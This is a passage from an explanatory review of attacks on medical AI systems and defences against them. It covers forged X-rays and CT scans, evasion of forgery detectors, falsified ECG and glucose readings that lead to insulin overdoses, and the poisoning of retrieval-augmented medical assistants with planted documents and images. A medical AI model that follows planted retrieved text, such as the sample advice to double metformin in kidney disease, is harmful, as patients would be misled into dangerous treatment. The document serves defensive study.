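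The radiologists rated image quality and gave diagnoses for the first set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 said that some images were AI-generated. The 41% in many news reports is this share of radiologists, not their accuracy in recognising fakes. It may partly reflect surprise, since Blum (2026) reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

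Once the radiologists knew some images were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set. Guessing would give about 50%. Individual scores on the first set ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) from RSNA, which publishes the journal *Radiology*. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that the most common clues were overly smooth bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue.

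The readers diagnosed the conditions shown in both real and synthetic X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. A reader who takes a synthetic X-ray as genuine will therefore probably reach the diagnosis the forger intended.

Tordjman and colleagues gave four vision-language models the same sorting task. On the first set, which contained fakes made by GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on RoentGen's images. The study ran between April and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the four models tested and GPT-4o as an image generator.

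AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result for an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. Radiologists have done worse with newer generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview to create chest X-rays showing disease, some from text alone and others from text and a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists caught 56% of the text-only fakes but 34% of those based on a real X-ray (30% when gpt-image-2 did the editing). They correctly accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays.

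Four-fifths of the images in that study were fake, and the readers knew they were looking for fakes. Forgeries in a hospital would presumably be rare. If one X-ray in 1,000 were a forgery based on a real picture, and readers performed as they did in the study, then among 100,000 X-rays they would catch 34 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly flag about 7,600 real images. Fewer than one in 200 flagged images would be a forgery. Radiologists in practice would probably flag far fewer images, but they would then catch fewer forgeries too.

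Fakes are easier to spot beside a real X-ray. When Wang and colleagues placed a fake that the reader had missed beside a real X-ray showing the same disease, the reader picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Hospitals rarely have such a matched image. They may have an earlier X-ray of the same patient, which could reveal a change in anatomy, but Wang and colleagues did not test this, and Jekyll is designed to keep the anatomy intact.

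### Software that looks for forgeries

A forensic detector is a classifier trained to find traces of editing instead of disease. Many were developed for photographs and faces and do not transfer well to scans. Mirsky and colleagues found that a method based on camera sensor noise did not work on their CT scans without adaptation, because the computation that builds each slice changes the noise. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), which introduces a dataset of images from twelve medical generators and six types of scan, also describes methods designed for natural or facial images as inadequate for medical ones.

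A detector can do very well on forgeries made by the same tool as its training examples. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, tested eight kinds of classifier, five of them deep networks, on CT-GAN's forgeries. The deep networks scored only 43% to 61% on whole slices, but reached 95% to 99% after the researchers cropped the images around the tampered spot and added flipped, shifted and rotated copies to the data. In a hospital nobody would know beforehand where to crop. Solaiyappan and Wen suggest the method only for added tumours, because a radiologist can see where those are, whereas a removed tumour leaves nothing to locate.

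Mangaokar and colleagues then showed that changing the forgery tool can defeat a detector. A detector called MesoNet, trained on Jekyll's forgeries, separated real from fake X-rays of enlarged hearts with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers added another discriminator to Jekyll and retrained it without using MesoNet. MesoNet's accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the share of forgeries it caught fell from 99% to 6%. On retinal photographs, its accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 83.4%. Several other changes to Jekyll, including new random starting points, did not evade MesoNet. The researchers could test each change against the detector, but an attacker without that access would have to guess which one worked.

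Researchers have tested newer detectors on fakes from generators not used in training. *MedForge* (2026) reports that existing detectors did much worse on four collections containing such fakes, while its own stayed above 89%. In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on fakes from one generator and tested it on fakes from ten, including nine it had not seen. Average accuracy was 96%. Two of the new test sets contained locally added or removed tumours, one made with CT-GAN and the other with Stable Diffusion.

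This improves on detectors that recognise a single tool, but part of the gain may come from how the researchers assembled the data. In *CTForensics*, all the authentic slices came from one public collection and the tampered ones came from elsewhere, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the collection. Two of the four collections in the *MedForge* test contained only fakes, and the researchers added real X-rays from a separate database. Comparing the same scan before and after tampering would be a better test. An average over ten generators can also hide a weakness, since perfect scores on eight and 80% on both tumour sets would still give 96%.

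Even a small error rate is a problem when a scan has many slices. The scans in CT-GAN's first trial averaged 224 slices each, so a detector that wrongly flagged 4% of authentic slices would raise about nine false alarms per patient. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the hospital would have to set it without examples of the forgeries it will face.

### Proof of origin

A digital signature lets a hospital check a scan for edits without judging how it looks. The signing device computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel does. It then uses a private key, a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores with the image. The viewing software recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks it against the signature with a matching public key, which need not be secret. An edited scan fails the check, and the attacker can't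 produce a new valid signature without the private key. A trusted organisation issues a certificate that links the public key to a particular scanner or person.

Checking digital signatures works equally well against forged tumours and invisible noise, and better image generators do not weaken it. Harmless changes such as cropping or compression also invalidate a signature, so hospital software must keep the original image or sign the new version. Every system that uses the image has to verify the signature. If only the radiologist's viewer does so, an attacker can still change the copy that goes to the model.

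Signatures are one of several protections, and each covers a different part of the route.

| Measure | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Scans travelling between two machines | Changes on either machine or in the archive |
| DICOM signature | The signed parts of the file, from signing until the check | Changes before signing; forgeries made with a stolen key |
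| Signature at capture | The file from the moment the scanner creates it | A hijacked scanner; a false source |
| Watermark in a real scan | The pixels, with some indication of where a change occurred | Changes before the watermark goes in |
| Watermark in a synthetic image | Readers, if the generator labels its output | Generators that add no label |

A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels. Tampering with a real scan damages the signal, which reveals the change. But the signal also adds noise, which Mirsky and colleagues suggest may be why they found no medical product that used watermarks. Solaiyappan and Wen note that embedding the watermark before the image is distributed also requires special hardware or software.

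In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues made their own inquiries into the use of signatures and encryption, with discouraging results. The DICOM format supported signatures and some PACS suppliers offered them, but the team had never seen them in use. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations said its hospitals did not encrypt internal PACS traffic because it was "not common practice", and some systems could not encrypt it. In 2026 RSNA still listed invisible watermarks and signatures linked to the technologist at capture as recommendations, which suggests that they are not yet routine, though the list doesn't show how many hospitals have them.

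If every scan were signed, an attacker would try to alter scans before signing. The device in the penetration test sat between the scanner's workstation and the network, so its changes would have been detected if the workstation had signed each scan and the viewer had checked the signature. Malware on the workstation could have altered the image before it was signed. An attacker who steals the private key can sign forgeries anywhere. The hospital can revoke the key once it discovers the theft, but it then has to work out which scans signed since the theft are authentic. If the viewer accepts unsigned files, an attacker may not need a key, because they can alter a scan and delete its signature.

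A signature also can't show that the source is honest. A clinic that wants to bill for unneeded surgery can forge a scan and sign it with its own valid key. A patient can send someone with a real tumour to the appointment under the patient's name, and the scanner will sign an unaltered image of the wrong person. Linking the signature to a technologist gives investigators a name, which may deter some staff, but the file still passes the check. Before an operation, a repeat scan on a machine outside the first clinic's control would test the finding. It would take more time and money and, for X-rays and CT, expose the patient to another dose of radiation.

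## How can false sensor readings change a diagnosis or a dose?

Heart monitors and insulin pumps work from a stream of readings, and a pump may deliver a dose before anyone questions the reading behind it, whereas a surgeon who doubts a scan can ask for another before operating. Defenders can check the stream for false values, because each reading should follow from the last and agree with other measurements of the same body. An attacker therefore has to keep false values physiologically plausible, meaning that a living patient could have produced them. A glucose level that jumps from 100 to 400 in five minutes would attract attention, but one that climbs over the hour after lunch would not.

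An attacker can disturb the sensor, alter its readings on their way to the model, or reorder the readings without changing their values.

### At the sensor and on the way to the model

The first of these attacks usually requires someone close to the patient. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on disrupting glucose monitors with electromagnetic radiation, and on using infrared light against the kind of camera some hospitals use to measure pulse and breathing. The paper did not test either attack. Encryption and digital signatures would not help here, just as they do not help when a scan is altered before signing.

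Sensors also go wrong without an attacker. According to *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, ordinary interference causes clinicians and software to misread heart traces. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 80% of reported adverse events with machine-learning devices involved missing or faulty data capture. Staff might therefore mistake deliberate interference for a loose electrode. However, crude interference is more likely to make a signal unreadable than to produce the specific misdiagnosis an attacker wants.

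An attacker who alters the data in transit, for instance on the Bluetooth link between a glucose monitor and a phone, has much finer control because they can replace a reading with a number of their choice. Patients often combine a sensor, phone, app and pump from different companies, so the app's maker cannot test every combination.

Weaknesses in two devices can also be worse together than separately. In an example from Elnawawy and colleagues, an attacker can change a glucose meter's readings but can only read the data on the patient's phone. The phone's seemingly minor weakness helps the attacker choose a believable false reading, because the data shows when the patient ate and took insulin.

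Mitra and colleagues examined 15 machine-learning devices and judged 11 susceptible to false data. They matched published attacks on each type of model with known weaknesses in the equipment around it, without testing the devices. This identifies possible routes of attack but doesn't show that anyone could complete an attack on those products.

### Smooth changes to a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line, and attacks designed for images leave obvious marks on it. The gradient attacks described earlier push each value up or down by a similar amount, which adds abrupt jumps between levels that no heart produces.

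In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a neural network that read single-lead ECGs, the kind that many portable devices record. They used smooth perturbations, which change gradually over time. The network then classified normal rhythms as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and atrial fibrillation as normal, both with 100% confidence. Han and colleagues describe the altered traces as indistinguishable from real ones to an expert. They could also combine and modify successful examples to make new ones, so blocking a list of known attack signals would achieve little.

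In another early experiment, *ECGadv* (2019), cardiologists labelled 12 original traces and three altered versions of each, in shuffled order. They gave every altered trace the same label as its original, but the classifier mislabelled the altered ones. A cardiologist who looked at the trace would therefore have corrected the error. But a continuous monitor is useful largely because nobody has to look at every beat, and if an attack makes the classifier label an abnormal rhythm as normal, nobody has a reason to check it.

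### Genuine heartbeats in the wrong order

Vashagh and Vashagh (2026), in *ConformalShift*, showed that an attacker can mislead a monitor without altering any heartbeat. The monitor they attacked catches ventricular ectopic beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, that a classifier has mislabelled.

The classifier gives each heartbeat a probability for each of five classes. The monitor then uses a method called conformal prediction to list every class that remains plausible, rather than only the most likely one. A class with probability *p* gets a score of 1 − *p*, and the monitor lists it if the score is no higher than a threshold *q*. Each class has its own threshold, which starts at 0.92, so a class initially needs a probability of at least 8% to be listed.

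The thresholds adapt. A physician later supplies the true class of each beat, and the monitor updates that class's threshold:

*q* → *q* + 0.08 × (*e* − 0.1)

Here *e* is 1 if the list left out the true class and 0 otherwise. An omission therefore raises the threshold by 0.072 and makes the monitor more inclusive, while a correct inclusion lowers it by 0.008. The threshold also drifts slowly back towards 0.92 between updates.

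The attacker delays some events so that later ones arrive first. Each event consists of a beat, its classifier output and its verified diagnosis. If feedback about a missed ventricular beat arrives late and feedback about correctly included ones arrives early, the threshold is too low when the next ventricular beat arrives, and the monitor requires a higher probability to list the ventricular diagnosis. In one successful attack, the classifier had given the target beat a 9.4% probability of being ventricular. In the normal order, the monitor would have listed the diagnosis at any probability above 4.1%, but after reordering it required 12.0% and dropped the diagnosis. The threshold had fallen by 0.079, close to the combined effect of one delayed miss and one extra correct inclusion.

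Vashagh and Vashagh searched for the most damaging order of the 16 or 24 events before each target, moving each event by at most four or eight places. They tested two classifiers built from decision trees on two public ECG collections, MIT-BIH and INCART. The table gives the results for targets that the classifier had missed but the monitor would normally have caught.

| Recordings | Classifier | Diagnoses suppressed | Success of random reordering |
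|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, not used to design the attack | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
| MIT-BIH, not used to design the attack | HistGradientBoosting | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| INCART | HistGradientBoosting | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |

Random delays rarely had this effect, so the danger comes from choosing the order in which events arrive. The attack succeeded in four of six attempts, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 90%. Halving how far events could be moved cut the successes from four to one, which suggests that limiting late delivery would help.

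The attacker in these tests also had full knowledge of the classifier and the monitor, and the heartbeats came from old recordings. The monitor received each verified diagnosis just two or four events later. If every heartbeat counts as an event, as it did in the recordings, the physician would have only a few seconds to label each one. A real system would probably collect feedback much more slowly, and the attack might work differently.

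Vashagh and Vashagh propose authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale feedback and limiting sudden changes in the threshold, but did not test these defences. Because the content of each event is genuine, a signature would reveal the attack only if it also covered the event's time or place in the sequence and the monitor checked them.

### Detecting a spliced ECG

The person wearing a sensor may falsify its readings. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, consider people who hide or fake a heart condition to mislead an employer, a court or an insurer. They recorded 54 people with a wearable ECG during activities such as sitting, climbing stairs and running. They then replaced parts of four-second segments with pieces of another person's ECG from the same activity, blending each join over a few samples.

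The best detector, which combines two kinds of neural network, caught 99.4% of the spliced segments, averaged over six splicing patterns. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 99.5%. Since half of the test segments were clean, these figures imply false alarms on about 0.5% of clean segments. A day contains 21,600 four-second segments, so a wearer whose data had not been tampered with would trigger about 110 false alarms a day, unless the software waited for several in a row before alerting anyone. A simpler network was almost as accurate with about a fifteenth of the computation, which matters for a battery-powered device, but its results varied more between training runs.

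The recordings came from real people and a real device, but the researchers made the splices themselves and assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. Most participants were young. In a patient whose heartbeat changes shape from one moment to the next, a genuine irregularity could look more like a splice. The researchers also do not describe keeping the people in the training data out of the test data, so the detector may do worse on people whose data it was not trained on.

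A detector that looks for joins also cannot catch a different person wearing the sensor throughout, because that recording contains no join. Deshpande and colleagues use a separate identity check for that case. They did not test either method on the smooth perturbations of Han and colleagues, which keep the patient's own heartbeat and contain no join.

### From a glucose reading to an insulin dose

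People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and too much or too little can be dangerous. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes an artificial pancreas as a loop in which a continuous glucose monitor measures glucose under the skin, a control algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Patients often add doses by hand to cover meals.

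Other systems advise the patient instead of controlling a pump. The monitor sends a reading about every five minutes, and a model uses recent readings, meals and insulin doses to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app turns the prediction into a recommended dose, which the patient can approve.

Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the automated insulin systems then on the market did not use machine learning, although some used other predictive algorithms. Experiments on neural networks therefore do not directly measure the risk to those systems, but a false reading can cause errors in any controller that relies on it.

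Suppose that a patient's true glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is also the target, and that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The correct dose is zero. An attacker changes the reading to 170:

advised dose = (170 − 110) / 50 = 1.2 units

glucose after the dose = 110 − (1.2 × 50) = 50 mg/dL

Elnawawy and colleagues say hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose, starts at 70 to 80 mg/dL, so this patient ends up well below that range. The fall equals the 60 mg/dL error in the reading. The fall would be the same for a patient who responded more strongly to insulin, because the formula would advise a proportionally smaller dose.

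This calculation leaves out food, exercise, insulin already active and the body's response to falling glucose. It treats insulin's effect as immediate and strictly proportional to the dose, although it builds up over hours. It uses a single reading instead of a prediction, and assumes that nothing limits the dose and that the patient neither feels unwell nor checks the reading. Some of the factors it ignores would make a real outcome milder. But an attacker who kept up the false readings could prompt further doses, unless the system accounted for the first.

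### The experiments on recorded patients

Elnawawy and colleagues tested this kind of attack on data from six patients in OhioT1DM, a public dataset with eight weeks of records from each patient. The maker of the commercial app they had in mind keeps its model secret, so they used a published neural network that predicts glucose.

The attacker could change only the readings from the continuous glucose monitor. Through a compromised phone, the attacker could also see finger-prick measurements, meals and insulin doses, but could not alter them. False readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The lower limits mark the start of high glucose in each state, and 499 was the highest value in the dataset. A program, URET, searched for the false readings that pushed the prediction furthest into the high range.

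The attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal. In the fasting tests, the success rate ranged from 67.4% for the most resistant patient to 100% for the most vulnerable. After meals, when the prediction had to pass the higher limit of 180, the range was 44.2% to 97.9%.

These figures may exaggerate what a real attacker could do. Elnawawy and colleagues call the attack black-box, but URET uses the model's prediction error to rank candidate readings, so an attacker would need to query the real model or have a good substitute. The researchers also based the Bluetooth break-in on published weaknesses and did not test the attack on a real monitor, pump or patient. Their limits kept each false reading within a possible range, but the rise from one reading to the next may still not be believable.

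The results also provide little evidence about whether neural networks are fragile. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is working correctly, as is one that reports a forged tumour. Most of the proposed defences therefore check the readings before the model uses them.

### Detectors trained on selected patients

An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags those that do not fit. Differences between patients make this difficult. If a patient's glucose is often high, a false high reading resembles their usual readings, and a detector trained on data from all patients learns to accept such values.

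In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on the patients whom a simulated attack affected least. They simulated the attack on 12 patients from the OhioT1DM dataset and scored the damage at each moment as the square of the change in predicted glucose, multiplied by a severity weight. The weight was 64 when low glucose appeared high, the most dangerous error, and 32 when normal glucose appeared high. The researchers chose these weights without specialist advice. They then grouped the patients by score. The less vulnerable group had three patients, who tended to have the largest share of normal readings.

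*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended this by adding some simulated attacks on the selected patients to the training data. It also tested the method on two large hospital datasets, used for predicting death and sepsis. The table combines results from both studies. Recall is the share of tampered readings that a detector catches, and percentage changes are relative to training on genuine data from all patients.

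| Detector | Recall, black-box attack on glucose (2025) | Precision, same test | Recall, white-box FGSM, three datasets (2026) | Precision in the FGSM check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | up 27.5% | down 5% | up 9.9% | 0.60 to 0.39 |
| One-class SVM | up 16.8% | up 7.5% | up 1.9% | 0.54 to 0.54 |
| MAD-GAN | stays at 1 | similar | no change | stays above 0.99 |

The first detector compares a reading with the most similar ones in its training data, the second draws a boundary around normal data, and the third, MAD-GAN, uses a GAN to learn how several signals change together. MAD-GAN detected every tampered reading in the glucose test even before patients were selected, so the selection only reduced the training data it needed.

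*ROAST* reports an average 16.2% rise in recall against black-box attacks across nine combinations of dataset and detector. Recall rose by 89.8% for one combination, the one-class SVM on the mortality data, and without it the average would be about 7%. In that dataset, the attacker had to set a heart rate produced by a pacemaker to between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The highest genuine value was 130, so a fixed alarm at that level would have caught every manipulated reading.

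Average recall across all datasets, attacks and five detectors was about 0.71 to 0.72, so the detectors missed more than a quarter of the tampered readings. For patients whom the researchers had left out of the training data, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Against PGD, the repeated gradient attack, the method's recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 achieved by training on all patients with the same kind of simulated attacks.

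Elnawawy and colleagues report precision but not the false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated from precision without knowing how much of the test data was tampered with. A detector that flagged every reading would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of readings that were tampered with. The one-class SVM's precision of 0.54 means that 46% of its alarms in the test were false. In ordinary use, where tampering is rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false. A glucose monitor produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine readings would interrupt the patient about 14 times a day.

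All these tests used recorded data, not devices in use, and the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could lower recall by looking for readings that mislead the model but appear normal to the detector. For now, the recall figures are best read as an upper estimate of the protection against a capable attacker.

### Second measurements and dose limits

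When a detector flags a reading in the system described in *ROAST*, the patient can review it and the sensor can measure again. If the second reading travels over the same compromised link, the attacker could change it too. A finger-prick test on a separate meter is a better check, especially if the patient reads the result on the meter's own screen. In the worked example, the meter would show about 110 instead of 170, and the patient would not take the insulin.

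But patients cannot prick a finger every five minutes, and glucose under the skin normally lags behind glucose in the blood, so the software would have to tolerate some disagreement. An attacker who stayed within that tolerance would go undetected but could do less harm. An error of 20 mg/dL would take the patient in the example from 110 to 90, which is still normal.

Comparing different signals, such as heart rate and blood pressure, also makes an attack harder. But the attacker in *ROAST* can read the other signals and choose a false value that agrees with them. A cross-check works best when it uses a measurement the attacker can neither alter nor predict. None of these studies tested such a check on a working device.

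A dose limit reduces the harm even when nobody has detected the attack. With a limit of half a unit, the glucose of the patient in the example would fall only to 85 mg/dL, but with a limit of one unit it would still fall to 60. A patient whose glucose really was 250 would need 2.8 units by the same formula, though, and the half-unit limit would withhold most of that dose. The limit also has to cover the total over several hours, or an attacker could cause a large overdose through repeated small doses.

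Some pumps stop delivering insulin when glucose falls too low. This protects against ordinary dosing errors, but a pump that relies on the same false readings will not detect the fall. Asking the patient to approve the dose has a similar weakness, because a reading of 170 mg/dL and a dose of 1.2 units are both unremarkable for someone with diabetes. *ROAST* describes a system with patient approval and safety interlocks, but Elnawawy and colleagues did not measure how many harmful doses either would stop.

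## How do planted documents change a medical AI's answers?

A false glucose reading affects one patient, and the attacker has to deliver it at the right moment. In a product that uses RAG, a false document can stay in the collection for months until someone asks a related question. But it can affect the answer only if the retriever selects it from thousands or millions of passages.

### How a retriever ranks passages

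A retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The dot product *q* · *d* is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The length of *q*, written ‖*q*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

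In the simplest case, the vectors count words. Suppose a clinician types "metformin dose kidney disease". Each of the four words occurs once, so the question's vector has length √4 = 2. An attacker has planted the sentence "Metformin dose in kidney disease: double the usual amount". The advice is dangerous because doctors lower the dose or stop the drug as the kidneys fail. The sentence has nine different words, so its vector has length √9 = 3, and it shares four words with the question. The cosine between the two vectors is therefore 4 / (2 × 3) = 0.67. The table compares the planted sentence with five passages invented to stand in for genuine ones.

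| Rank | Passage | Count of "metformin", "dose", "kidney", "disease" | Vector length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted sentence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Guideline on metformin in kidney disease | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Metformin drug label | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Review of diabetes drugs in kidney disease | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Trial of metformin in heart disease | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
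| 6 | Dosing of another drug after a kidney transplant | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.30 |

If the software passes the top five passages to the model, the planted sentence comes first and the transplant passage is left out. The planted sentence ranks first because it contains little besides the question. The guideline covers other topics too, so its vector is less similar to the question's.

Real retrievers are more sophisticated. Some give extra weight to words that are rare in the collection. Dense retrievers use a neural network to compute embeddings, so a passage can match a question without sharing any words with it.

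A planted item that reaches the top five may still not change the answer, because the guideline in second place gives the correct advice, which the model may also have learned in training. The attack works only if the retriever returns the planted item and the model follows it over the other passages and what it learned in training. If the retriever returns the item for half of the questions, and the model follows it half of those times, a quarter of the answers change.

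### Copying the question into the document

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested the first condition on real retrievers. They took a question, appended the text they wanted the model to receive, and added the combined text to the collection as a document. An attack succeeded if the question then retrieved this document among the top two results.

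The experiments covered 225 medical set-ups, one for each combination of three document collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text. The collections were medical textbooks (about 126,000 passages), the clinical reference StatPearls (301,000) and a sample of 2 million PubMed abstracts. The planted text included invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and passages written for general-knowledge questions.

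Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were at least 95% in every set-up that used medical exam questions from MedQA, but only 58% to 64% for a set of biomedical research questions with the general-purpose retriever Contriever. Xian and colleagues suspect that long questions make the attack easier because the added text changes their overall meaning less. In a smaller test on legal questions, success rates were 78% to 92%.

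Many of the figures for StatPearls and PubMed are identical to two decimal places, although the PubMed sample is nearly seven times as large. The 225 results therefore provide less evidence than 225 independent results would.

This attacker has to know roughly what people will ask. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions so that they no longer exactly matched the planted copies, the success rate stayed around 80% in most cases. Xian and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might ask, and reached a success rate of 92% with Contriever on PubMed. But they applied the same procedure to those questions, so the result doesn't measure how well an attacker could predict what a real doctor will type.

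The attacker also has to get the document into the collection. Xian and colleagues argue that this is feasible because PubMed is public. Anyone can read PubMed, but adding to it generally requires publishing in a journal it indexes. An abstract that opened with an exam question would also look odd. Their other examples, a new Wikipedia page and a fake patient in an existing database, seem easier to add. These experiments measured only retrieval, so they do not show how many answers would have changed.

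### Why the copy ranks so high

Write *f*(*q*) for the question's embedding, *p* for the planted text, and *q* ⊕ *p* for the document that joins the two. Xian and colleagues found that adding *p* moves the embedding in a direction roughly perpendicular to the question:

*f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) + *v*, where *f*(*q*) · *v* ≈ 0

Their measure of similarity is the dot product, without dividing by the lengths. The planted document's score is then

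*f*(*q*) · *f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*) + *f*(*q*) · *v* ≈ *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*)

The planted text barely changes the score, so the document matches the question about as well as the question matches itself. This pattern has been observed but not proved. The average measured angle between the question and the shift caused by the planted text was 92° to 99°, close to a right angle.

Genuine passages score much lower, since an answer seldom reads like its question. With Contriever, the five best textbook passages were about 70° from the question on average and scored 15% to 28% of what the question scored against itself. MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical text, left attackers a smaller gap to exploit, with angles of 41° to 53° and scores of 45% to 69%.

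Ranking by cosine would shrink the gap further, because the shift makes the planted document's vector longer. If *v* were as long as *f*(*q*), the planted document would be 45° from the question, with a cosine of 0.71. It would still easily outrank a genuine passage at 70° with Contriever (cosine 0.34), but only narrowly outrank one at 48° with MedCPT (0.67).

### A detector based on the same geometry

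Since planted documents stay close to the question and genuine ones lie in other directions, a defender can look for documents that are far from the genuine ones. Xian and colleagues start with a set of trusted documents related to the questions they want to protect. They compute the average embedding *μ* and the covariance matrix *S*, which records how the entries vary together. Each new document with embedding *X* then gets a score:

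*s*(*X*) = (*X* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*X* − *μ*), with Σ = (1 − *β*)*S* + *β*(tr(*S*)/*d*)*I*

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a document is from the average, giving more weight to directions in which genuine documents hardly differ. Embeddings have so many entries (*d*) that *S* is hard to invert reliably, so in the second formula the defender blends in the average variance, tr(*S*)/*d*, equally in every direction. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much is blended in. The detector rejects any document that scores higher than 95% of the trusted ones.

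The detection method caught nearly all planted documents in almost every set-up, and more than 95% of those made with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack. Checking only the length of the embedding worked with the retrieval model Contriever, but not in general.

The threshold rejects about 5% of genuine documents even if they resemble the trusted set. In a collection of 2 million abstracts, the defender would have to review 100,000 documents or lose them. The defender also needs trusted documents on every topic worth protecting. An adaptive attacker could leave out the copied question and write something that reads like an ordinary abstract. This would probably make the document harder to detect, but it would then have to outrank genuine passages without its near-perfect match to the question.

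### Contradictory images and reports

Some systems retrieve images as well as text. When a clinician submits an X-ray, the retriever finds similar X-rays in the collection and passes their reports to a vision-language model. An attacker can plant an image and a report together in that collection.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer*, built MedThreatRAG, an attack on collections that accept regular contributions from users or automated feeds. They describe an attacker who can add image-text pairs but cannot see the model's parameters. However, the equations for their strongest attack use gradients, which such an attacker would need a substitute model to compute.

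The planted material consisted of false reports, synthetic X-rays tuned to match many questions, and pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other. The contradictory pairs still match closely in the retriever's embedding space, so the contradiction doesn't lower their ranking. In one example, a model correctly reported an area of pneumonia in the right lower lung before the attack, but answered afterwards that the lungs appeared clear.

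The table shows accuracy on questions about two public collections of chest X-rays, at the stronger of two attack settings.

| Model | X-rays | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | False text, 35% | Text and images, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | IU-Xray | 75.5% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 89.8% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-VL | IU-Xray | 71.7% | 82.9% | 70.2% | 66.3% |
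| Qwen-VL | MIMIC-CXR | 72.0% | 86.0% | 72.8% | 68.7% |

In all four cases, answers under the combined attack were worse with retrieval than without it. The largest fall in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was from 79.0 to 51.4. False text alone caused about four-fifths of the loss in accuracy, so the contradiction between image and report mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests.

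Zuo and colleagues call the 35% "perturbation density". If this means that the attacker wrote 35% of the collection, that is a very large share. At a density of 15%, all four systems were still more accurate than they were without retrieval.

They tested no defences, but recommend checking that each report agrees with its image. Because the attack deliberately raises the similarity between the image's embedding and the report's, a check based on that similarity might pass the pair. A separate model that read the image and compared its findings with the report would have a better chance of catching a mismatch.

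### An attack that doesn't need the question

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted far fewer items and assumed the attacker knows none of the users' questions. The attacker needs only a sample of images like those in the collection, which the researchers say the attacker can gather by querying the system.

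Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form clusters, and a new patient's X-ray will probably fall into one of them. The attack, M³Att, sorts the sample into 40 clusters and averages the 50 images nearest each centre to get a target. For each target, it then uses PGD, the repeated gradient attack described earlier, to move one image's embedding towards it. When the attacker can't see the retriever's parameters, M³Att estimates the gradient by making small random changes and measuring their effect. In this mode, one image takes about 4.4 minutes and all 40 take about three hours.

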